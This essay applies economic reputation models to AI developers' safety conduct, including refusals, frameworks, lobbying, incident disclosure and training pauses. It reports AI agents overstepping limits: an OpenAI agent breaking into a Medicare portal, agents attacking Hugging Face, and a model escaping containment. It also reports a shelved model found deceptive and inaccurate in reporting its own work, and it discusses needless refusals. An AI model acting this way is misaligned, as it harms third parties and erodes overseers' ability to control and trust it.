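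A small change to the illustration allows for such customers. Let s be the belief that a developer prevents disasters, and let f be the belief that its products rarely refuse harmless requests. One audience pays A × s and the other pays B × f. Suppose that raising s from 0 to 1 lowers f by k. The developer then gains

A − k × B.

This is the original illustration when k is 1, and the two audiences don't conflict when k is 0. The table shows the value of a reputation for preventing disasters when A is 5, using the same values of B as before.

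| B | k = 1 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 4.55 |
| 7 | −2 | 1.5 | 4.3 |

Preventing disasters costs the developer 1, the same as strict conduct did before. When k is 1, the developer invests only in the first row. When k is 0.5, it invests in all three rows, even where the audience that dislikes refusals pays more than the one that fears disasters. The models of direct opposition would wrongly predict that it stops investing in two of them.

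The value of k depends on the safeguard. Keeping experimental agents in a secure environment affects no customer's requests, so k should be close to 0. A crude filter that blocks every question about viruses would have a high k, because it would also block medical students' questions. A better filter would lower k, and a model with better judgement might even make k negative by reducing both refusals and disasters.

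Some conflicts would remain no matter how good the technology became. A developer cannot both allow and forbid autonomous weapons, and it cannot satisfy people who want it to stop building more powerful models while also selling such models to customers who want them soon. Economic models of opposed preferences fit these disputes best.

Audiences may also misjudge k. If the public can't see how well a developer prevents disasters, it may treat frequent refusals as a sign of care. A developer could then improve its reputation for safety by refusing more, even if the extra refusals prevented no disasters.

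### Which quantities can be estimated

The easiest quantity to measure in these formulas may be k, at least for filters and refusals. A developer can give its model dangerous and harmless requests and count how many of each a new safeguard blocks. But these counts measure the safeguard's effect on conduct, while the formula requires its effect on what audiences believe.

Parts of A and B appear in contracts and penalties. The Pentagon's $200 million contract is one component of B, for one buyer and one kind of restriction. Anthropic has annualised revenue of $81 billion, so it would make up for losing the contract if its reputation for keeping such limits won or preserved roughly one dollar of revenue in every 400. It would need more if contractors left too. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it has gained that much, because customers seldom say what they would have done if it had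 given in.

California's penalties are better treated as a reduction in the net cost of strict conduct. If a loose developer would be fined F with probability q, being strict saves it q × F on average. In the original illustration with B at 4.5, an expected fine of a little over 0.5 would make strictness worthwhile, as would a subsidy of that size. But estimates of F for OpenAI range from $400,000 to billions, and q is unknown.

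Strictness may cost more than any of these payments. Suppose that Anthropic's annualised revenue is growing by $8.1 billion a month, that all this growth depends on new models, and that delaying training by six weeks delays the growth by six weeks. The company would then earn about $0.9 billion less per month for as long as its revenue stayed six weeks behind. This estimate is very crude, since existing models also bring in new customers and a competitor might win some of them during the delay. But if it is roughly right, each month of lower revenue would cost Anthropic more than four times the value of the Pentagon contract.

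A share price is largely a forecast of how customers, governments and courts will affect a company's profits, so simply adding investors' payments to A or B would count the same money twice.

The formulas require an estimate of how much a particular act, such as delaying a model, changes each audience's beliefs about the developer, and beliefs are harder to measure than money. A researcher could ask the same business customers or officials before and after the act how likely they think the company is to keep its commitments. Revenue and share prices can't replace such a survey, because they also reflect beliefs about things other than safety.

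## What each audience can see of an AI developer's safety conduct

In Bar-Isaac and Deb's model, reputation can help a firm when both of its opposed audiences see everything it does, and can hurt it when each audience sees only a part. AI developers fall between these two cases. Anyone can read their published safety policies, but only some officials see what they ask for in private, and hardly anyone outside the companies can see how they use their newest models internally.

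### Who can see what

| Conduct | Who can see it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Everyone | Whether the developer will keep to them |
| System cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results | Everyone | How the developer ran the tests |
| Refusals | Users, and anyone who tests the model | Whether they prevented any harm |
| Contract terms | The developer and its customer | What the customer does with the model |
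| Lobbying and government briefings | The officials involved | What the developer tells other people |
| Reports to outside evaluators | The evaluators, and anyone they may tell | What the developer left out |
| Internal use of new models, and security | Some of the staff | Almost everything, to outsiders |
| Tests that nobody ran | The people who decided against them | What the tests would have found |

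Safety frameworks, in which developers say how they will test for dangerous abilities and respond to them, are the part of safety conduct that comes closest to being visible to every audience. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts grade nine developers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Five of the nine had published a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they came close to a danger limit. Every audience could read about these changes. It is harder to tell whether a developer keeps its remaining commitments, because few frameworks give numerical limits.

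Contract terms usually stay private, though the public learned about them through Anthropic's disagreement with the Pentagon. Even a developer may not know how a customer uses its model. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, faced questions about a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. According to the Future of Life Institute, he said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but maintained that the use stayed within the company's limits because a human had made the final decision.

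Of the nine developers, only OpenAI disclosed when outside testing of its models took place relative to its own use of them. It said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The index advises OpenAI to assess the risks before such use, which seems sensible, but the other eight developers gave critics nothing as specific to object to.

### A bill for lawmakers' eyes

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping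 its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would need to persuade a federal court. The bill would also override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

In June, Anthropic had publicly called for governments to be able to block or deter the release of models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. It also asked Congress to leave state AI laws alone unless Congress passed a "rigorous" federal law, as a Reuters story in the Miami Herald reported. The draft seems to offer the government a narrower power than the public statement did, because a risk can be significant without being imminent.

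Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson first said the draft bill contained the proposals in the company's published framework, which it had been promoting to lawmakers since June. After several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said that the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

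The critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker. The draft would require courts to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that it doesn't tell them to consider the harm of leaving the model available. But Hashim thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in its rules for company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

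Anthropic's private offer looks like catering because the terms upset another audience once it saw them, but Anthropic could not have expected to hide them for good, since Congress can't pass a secret bill. Private drafting is also common. Semafor reports that both developers and advocacy groups gave Senate staff comments on the unpublished text of another AI bill. Hashim explains the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from a government that had already targeted it. If so, the company wanted what was in the draft, and its public position was a less reliable guide to its preferences.

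Other developers also lobby in ways that most people hear about only through the press. OpenAI wrote to Massachusetts lawmakers objecting to AI provisions that Anthropic supported and suggesting a requirement closer to one in an Illinois bill, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. The AI Safety Index's experts found that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. They credited Anthropic with a generally positive approach to policy, but the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for the index on June 3, more than four months before the draft leaked.

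### A breach that took months to report

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a question about medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

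OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review covering billions of agent runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff there noticed the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived.

In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information, deleted data or given itself lasting access. It also offered to brief the agency. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*) and complained to its chief executive, Sam Altman (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

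OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach and had known what happened for at least the last 29 of those days. It may have needed the time to check the details, or it may have been reluctant to report them. The email went to a public inbox, which is a normal place to report a software flaw, but it reported a break-in by OpenAI's own agent.

The models assume that a firm always knows what it has done, even when others cannot see it. During the earlier 54 days, however, OpenAI may not have known what its own agent had done, because it had not yet gone back through the records. If so, a disclosure rule could have produced an earlier report only if it also made OpenAI check those records sooner.

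### A dispute over contact with an evaluator

Employees see much that outsiders cannot, so every other audience depends partly on what employees are free to say. On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The three denied mishandling sensitive information in an open letter on October 8, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

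OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found breaches of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, ABC News, 2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit the company had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He added that talking to METR was his job. The letter said Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

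Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI could give the same explanation whether it was protecting real secrets or punishing its staff for being too open, and it might have to reveal the sensitive information to prove its case. METR had published a detailed report on the attack in late August, so the dispute did not keep METR's findings from the public.

The dismissals may still reduce what outsiders learn next time, since the three researchers' former colleagues may now say less to evaluators, even when they are allowed to talk. The researchers said they feared that OpenAI's statements about them had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Before these dismissals, the panel had judged OpenAI's record inconsistent with its policy.

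### What the scorecards measure

The AI Safety Index grades developers separately on how much they share with the public and how they engage with policy.

| Developer | Overall grade | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | D− |

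Eight of the nine developers did better on information sharing than overall. This is consistent with developers putting more effort into conduct that everyone can see, but it is only weak evidence because the panel judged each area by different criteria and may have been more lenient on information sharing.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies a score out of 100 based only on what they disclosed about their data, computing power, models, testing and effects on society. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18 (Stanford University, 2025), while OpenAI lost 14 points and Anthropic 5.

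Some of that fall comes from changes to the index itself. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the criteria, made them harder to meet, and added four companies that all scored poorly. But some companies had clearly become less open. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model, but it did not do so in 2025.

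The scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. That resembles partial pooling. If a developer gains from looking about as open as its competitors but gains nothing from looking more open, careful and careless developers will disclose similar amounts, and readers will learn little from the scores about which developers are careful.

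Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were much more open and took the top three places. Business customers may be better able than consumers to demand information before they buy, although the index doesn't test this. Companies that wrote their own reports for the researchers also tended to score higher, so a low score can partly reflect unwillingness to prepare a report. Anthropic was one of six companies whose information the researchers had to collect themselves.

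Neither index can establish that a developer is careful. Companies publish many test results, but Wan and colleagues found that developers often explain too little about their methods for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, and a model that has already seen the questions may score higher than it should. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume official reports are true. Much of what the scorecards count, even when it looks technical, is therefore closer to cheap talk than to proof.

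### What the law requires

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, share some internal assessments confidentially and protect whistleblowers, as The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* described the bill. Under the final law, those assessments cover catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models. State officials can therefore see conduct that the public almost never sees.

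New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and developers of the most powerful ones to also report serious incidents to regulators without undue delay. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires independent audits.

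Anthropic argued in 2025 that without SB 53, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back on safety and disclosure. A legal minimum reduces the advantage of disclosing less than one's competitors. It also lets the state act against a developer that breaks its own published policy.

How a law defines a reportable incident matters as much as its reporting deadline. OpenAI took at least 29 days after recording the Medicare breach to tell Australia about it, almost twice as long as California allows. But California's law, as passed, requires developers to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. The breach may not have qualified, and even if it had, a report to California would not have informed Australia.

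### What a disclosed incident reveals

An incident report is evidence both that something went wrong and that the developer noticed and disclosed it. Suppose that in any year a careful developer has a 30% chance of a serious incident and, if one happens, a 90% chance of finding and disclosing it. A careless developer has a 90% chance of an incident but only a 30% chance of finding and disclosing it. Each then has a 27% chance of disclosing an incident. An audience that thought the two types equally likely will still think so whether or not the developer discloses an incident.

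A law requiring developers to report every incident they find can change this, but its effect depends on why the careless developer disclosed so few. It may have found nine in ten incidents and hidden most of them, or found only three in ten because it wasn't looking.

| | Careful developer reports | Careless developer reports | Belief that it is careful after a report | After no report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
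| No law | 27% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| Law, if the careless developer was hiding incidents | 27% | 81% | 25% | 79% |
| Law, if the careless developer was not looking | 27% | 27% | 50% | 50% |

If developers were hiding incidents, the law makes both reports and silence informative. It also makes each report more damaging, even for a careful developer with bad luck, which gives every developer a reason to look less hard for incidents. If developers were not looking for incidents, the law changes nothing, because the reporting deadline starts only when a developer discovers one.

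Even if California is right that OpenAI kept most of its incidents from the public, that doesn't show how OpenAI compares with other developers, which may have had fewer incidents or counted them less carefully. The Future of Life Institute similarly notes that developers with no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers are not necessarily accountable.

An audience can learn more from the details of an incident than from the number of reports. OpenAI found the Medicare breach through its own review, whereas, according to California, it learned about the attack on Hugging Face from the victim. A developer that usually finds its own incidents is probably looking for them. How quickly it contains them and whether the same failure happens again are also harder to explain away than a count.

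Refusals are ambiguous in another way. Suppose a crude filter refuses 20% of harmless requests, a precise one refuses 2%, and both stop 95% of dangerous requests. A user who thinks the two filters equally likely, and then has one harmless request refused, should be 91% sure that the filter is crude, but has learned nothing about how well it stops dangerous requests. Most people never make a dangerous request, so the only refusals they see are needless ones.

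### What outside evaluators can change

Outside evaluators can find incidents that a developer missed and check claims that other audiences would have to take on trust. If they publish their findings, everyone can see what only the developer could see before. Some findings are better kept private. A public list of security weaknesses would help thieves, and in Koessler's model, a firm with provable claims may reveal more to each audience separately than to both at once. But when only officials receive a report, customers and voters have to judge the developer by what those officials then do.

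Evaluators can have the same conflict of interest as rating agencies. The AI Safety Index found that almost no developer had a truly independent review of its safety tests, and that Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid some of their outside testers. Under Anthropic's draft bill, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects evaluators to compete by offering the "least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Even with a fixed fee, an evaluator could be lenient to win the next contract. The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators, which could help if a lenient one risked losing its licence.

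The draft would also require evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. This would stop a developer from withholding the worst findings, but it would not reveal a danger that nobody had tested for.

An agreed list of tests could make some of those gaps visible. The AI Safety Index looks for human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous, and found that none of the nine developers had run one on the main model it assessed. Few people would have noticed this without a list of expected tests, which lets an audience treat a missing result as a warning, much as a bond rater can be suspicious of a firm that won't open its books. According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so developers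 and the evaluators they pay could largely decide which tests to leave out.

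## What the models predict for AI developers and how the record compares

Economists built these models without AI developers in mind, so applying them means assuming that a developer's audiences behave like those in the model. Each prediction is only as reliable as that assumption.

| Model | What a developer should do | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Two payments, A and B | Become less strict in public as the audience for loosening pays more | Audiences pay for what they believe about the developer, and not only for its products |
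| Morris's adviser | Hold back true warnings that sound alarmist or self-serving, or exaggerate its caution if people suspect it of laxity | Listeners can't check what it says, and it wants influence later |
| Ely and Välimäki's mechanic | Avoid honest conduct that looks careless | Audiences can leave, and can't tell bad luck from carelessness |
| Bar-Isaac and Deb's manager | Compromise in public, cater in private, or settle for one audience | Each audience cares how the developer treats the other |
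| Frenkel's rating agency | Be lenient to a few large customers who return | Those customers learn more about its leniency than the public does |

Causes other than reputation can produce the same conduct. Competition may leave a developer little choice, safeguards cost money, and laws require some of them. The developer's leaders may also believe what they say, or have learned something new about the risks. Conduct that fits a model's prediction is therefore weak evidence for the model unless these other causes would not produce it.

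### Loosening while rivals race ahead

In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and it would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to this clause and to a change that made testing for disinformation risks voluntary. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework had a similar clause, under which the company's use of some protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted them.

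Anthropic went further on February 24, 2026, when it released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). The earlier policy required the company to stop training a model that reached a certain level of ability unless it could be certain the model would be safe. The new version dropped that pledge, according to Semafor.

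The company's reasons were mostly about its rivals. It argues in the policy that if only one developer paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer quotes this passage and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who said that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

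Anthropic presented the change as good for safety, and it added regular risk reports and a published roadmap of safety goals. The change resembles the reversal that the two-payment illustration predicts, but a firm whose audience for looseness pays more (B = 7, A = 5) would want to look loose even if strictness were free, so it would advertise its loosening. Anthropic behaved more like the firm at B = 4.5, which would still gain from looking strict, but by less than strictness costs.

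Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is also a poor example of a reversal, because the company kept the limits that this customer wanted removed. The pledge it gave up was unrelated to the Pentagon's complaint.

Competitive pressure explains the February change better, and it differs from concern for reputation even though both work through customers. A customer who leaves for a more capable model is paying for capability and would leave even if they knew exactly how careful each company was. B, by contrast, measures what an audience pays because it believes a developer is loose.

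Which safeguards developers cut first could help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a developer has two safeguards that cost the same, one public and one hidden from outsiders. If it is short of time or money, it should cut the hidden one first, because that one earns no goodwill. If it is trying to please an audience that likes looseness, it should cut the public one, because nobody would notice a cut to the hidden one. Anthropic dropped one costly public commitment and added some cheaper public ones, which looks more like saving money, but outsiders don't know what happened to its hidden safeguards.

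The stated reasons can't settle the matter either. A developer that had loosened to please its customers would probably also blame its competitors.

### What a pledge is worth after a revision

Commentators disagreed about how much the February revision should damage Anthropic's reputation. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sees it as a matter of trust, because the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes inside Anthropic, maintains that the mistake was making such specific commitments, and prefers aspirational goals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* narrowly sides with Karnofsky, arguing that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that the company won't follow in practice.

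Both views can be right. If Anthropic would have broken its pledge when the time came, dropping it early gave its audiences accurate information sooner. But those audiences then have less reason to rely on its other pledges, since they have seen it revise one when keeping it became burdensome. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also took effect on July 8, less than five months after *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). A policy that changes this often is a poor guide to what a company will do under pressure, though it is still decent evidence of what the company intends now.

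In Levine and Fudenberg's theorem, a firm benefits when its audience thinks it might be a type that always does the same thing. If the firm explicitly says that its commitments depend on its rivals, that becomes harder to believe. But an audience that had never believed the pledge would have lost nothing.

### The race to the top

The closest thing to an application of these ideas to AI developers is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the chief executive of Anthropic. It describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good conduct puts market-like pressure on the others. Amodei says many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

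Each such recruit raises A for the companies that lack the practice. If adopting the practice lowers a company's payoff by 3 and each lost recruit lowers it by 0.5, the company should adopt the practice once it expects to lose more than six recruits. This pressure can work even when most of the company's customers don't care about safety, because a few researchers can be worth a great deal to the company.

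Recruiting puts pressure on companies to match a practice only while some competitor still offers it. When the strictest company drops a pledge, its rivals stop losing people for lacking it. GovAI has a similar worry, that other developers will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, however, had already added their clauses about rivals the year before.

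Amodei gives no figures, and he has an obvious interest in the theory, which justifies building powerful AI to influence others who build it. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Still, his claim is easy to test. If he is right, practices that job candidates can see should spread among developers faster than practices that are just as easy to adopt but that candidates can't see. A new law, or a change in what researchers believe about the danger, should spread both kinds.

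### A stricter second half of 2026

Developers then became more cautious, at least in public. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated environment. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Dupré, 2026) likewise says the company gave security and alignment as its reasons. OpenAI says it also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. At the end of that month it shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

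Anthropic announced its training delay on November 30, the same day that OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects from teams that advance its models, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

In a model of reputation, a rise in A would explain this. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, more people wanted strictness, and some of them were about to gain power. Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will control Congress from January, after an election in which voters signalled that they were "unhappy about AI".

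The rival explanation is that developers learned something. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September for slowing down because AI had begun to help build its successors faster and because the July attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do. He thought a more capable group might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. He also argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time.

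The order of events slightly supports new evidence as the explanation, since OpenAI's August pause and Amodei's September essay both came before the election. But the attack changed both what audiences wanted and what developers knew, so dates alone can't separate the explanations. Anthropic's delay is more useful because the company says no incident caused it. The delay could have been a response to the new Congress, although Amodei had already committed himself to the idea of slowing down.

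Developers' behavior after public attention fades should be more revealing. If safety tests keep giving worrying results but newspapers and legislators lose interest, a developer that slowed down for its reputation should speed up again, while one that slowed down because of the evidence should not.

Law alone explains some of the visible caution. OpenAI defines the risks in its Frontier Governance Framework by reference to California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, and describes the document as focused on specific regulatory obligations. If caution comes from the law, it should appear around when a duty begins, at every developer the law covers, including those whose customers don't care about it. Caution that comes from reputation should vary with a developer's audiences and sometimes exceed what the law requires. The training delays belong to this second group because no law required them.

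### How much a pause costs

Audiences can learn whether a developer is careful from a pause only if a careless developer would not have paused. Suppose a reputation for care is worth 3 to any developer, and a pause costs 4 in lost sales. A careful developer also values the lower risk for its own sake, at 2, so its net cost is 2 and it pauses. A careless developer bears the full cost of 4 and does not pause. If the lost sales fall to 2, the careless developer pauses too, and audiences can no longer distinguish the two by whether they pause.

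In September, OpenAI may have been in the second position. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company was weighing a slowdown just as heavy use of its newest model strained its computing capacity. It had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A pause could have cost OpenAI little, because chips that aren't training a model may be able to serve paying customers. *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* (BFM.ru, 2026) quotes experts who doubted that OpenAI would really give time away to competitors and suspected that it was partly seeking publicity.

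OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). One way to check would be to see what ended the pause. A pause meant to save computing power should end when more chips arrive, while a pause for safety should continue until the promised safeguards are ready, even if chips arrive weeks earlier.

Anthropic's delay looks like a larger sacrifice. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader replied that moving so many researchers to safety work made it more than a delay. That seems right, because a company can make up for a late start more easily if its staff keep preparing in the meantime than if they are working on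 something else. However, Anthropic chose the length and timing itself, whereas the pledge it dropped in February would have forced it to stop at the moments when stopping would have hurt it most.

### Warnings that sound self-serving

The adviser in Morris's model hides a true message because a biased adviser would send it too. An AI developer that warns about its own technology has the same problem, because a developer that wanted publicity, or rules that would hold back its competitors, might issue the same warning. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic's warnings had brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to suit the companies it covers.

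A simplified version of the model shows when this matters most. Suppose an official thinks a developer is equally likely to be sincere or self-serving. A self-serving developer always warns of serious danger, while a sincere one warns only if the danger exists. If the official puts the chance of serious danger at 20%, a warning lowers the official's estimate that the developer is sincere from 50% to 17%. If a public accident has already raised the chance of danger to 80%, a warning lowers that estimate only to 44%. A sincere developer that wants to keep its influence therefore has a reason to wait for an accident before it warns.

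Amodei called for slowing down after a public accident, which is consistent with Morris's model but also with the accident having changed his mind, as he says it did. Documents from before July would help distinguish the two explanations. Morris's model would fit if a developer's staff had already concluded that the industry was moving too fast and the company kept this to itself until the attack made it easier to say, but not if they reached that conclusion only afterwards.

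There is some evidence of self-restraint. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic had asked for weaker policies than it thought the situation needed, because nothing stronger had seemed possible. But any sensible negotiator might do this. A speaker who fears looking like an alarmist plays down the danger itself, while a pragmatist describes it in full and then asks for what they can get. Amodei's public writing mostly describes the danger openly, including a prediction that agents might soon take over the internet.

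Judging by Morris's own numbers, a developer that really expects a catastrophe is also unlikely to stay silent. In his model, an adviser with no other reason to fear a bad reputation hides her information only if later decisions matter about 26 times as much as the current one. Such a developer is unlikely to think that its future influence matters so much more than its current decision.

The opposite distortion seems more likely for OpenAI, which people have suspected of laxity since July. An adviser suspected of laxity gains by sounding more cautious than she is. On November 30, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of it, and they called on every leading developer to make the same commitment.

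A developer gives up little by making such a promise if it depends on an agreement that may never come. If an agreed limit would reduce OpenAI's payoff by 20, and there is a 5% chance that its rivals accept one, the proposal reduces its expected payoff by 1. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that the company will discover how hard such an agreement is to reach. But a sincere developer would also want its rivals to agree, since, as OpenAI says, cautious companies would otherwise fall behind. The proposal would be better evidence of sincerity if OpenAI accepted some limit before its rivals did.

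### Disclosures and the shelved model

The honest mechanic avoids necessary repairs that a dishonest mechanic would also do. Similarly, a careful AI developer may withhold an honest report of an incident that also happens to careless developers, such as an agent escaping during a test.

The mechanic's customers all leave in the end, but an AI developer's probably won't, because they can judge much of the product for themselves. They can see whether its code runs or its translation makes sense. In the earlier example, hiring the mechanic was worth 1 − 1.5µ to a motorist, where µ is the probability that she is bad. Suppose that customers also get a benefit g that they can check and that doesn't depend on µ. Buying is then worth

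1 + g − 1.5µ.

If g is at least 0.5, this never falls below zero, even for a customer certain that the developer is careless. Sales continue, so the developer can keep adding to its record, unlike a mechanic without customers.

Customers who stay whatever they think of a developer's safety do little to punish carelessness, especially when it harms other people. The audiences most likely to walk away are those that get no direct benefit from the product, such as a safety researcher deciding where to work or an outside evaluator deciding whether to be publicly associated with the developer. A developer may therefore hide things from these audiences even though it is in no danger of losing its users.

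Fear of lawsuits could produce the same silence, since California is now using incidents at OpenAI in a case against the company. A legislature could distinguish this motive from concern for reputation by protecting developers from liability for incidents they publish promptly. Reports should then increase if lawsuits were the problem, but not if reputation was, because the public would still read them. If developers could instead report confidentially but without protection from lawsuits, reports should increase only if reputation was the problem.

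The mechanic also does needless tune-ups to prove that she is honest. A developer under suspicion could similarly hold back a model that was safe enough to release. GPT-6.1 Astra might look like an example. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, but said on September 28 that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

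Two details suggest that the decision was not made for show. OpenAI confirmed it only after the *Wall Street Journal* had broken the story, whereas a company that wanted credit would normally announce it. The model also had specific faults. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done. These scores come from OpenAI itself, but a company would not usually invent bad results for its own model.

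A single decision can't rule out mixed motives. With a longer series of decisions, outsiders could compare models with similar test results and check whether OpenAI was more likely to withhold one when people were accusing it of carelessness. If OpenAI decided on test results alone, the accusations should make no difference.

### Public compromise and private catering

Anthropic and OpenAI both took a middle position on November 30, where every audience could see it. Amodei called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued for slowing down enough to make it safe. He outlined a law with five elements:

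- assessments of risk
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators who work inside the companies
- speed limits on AI that improves itself
- control over the pace of the leading models

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* similarly calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and proposes limits on how far AI may exceed people's abilities.

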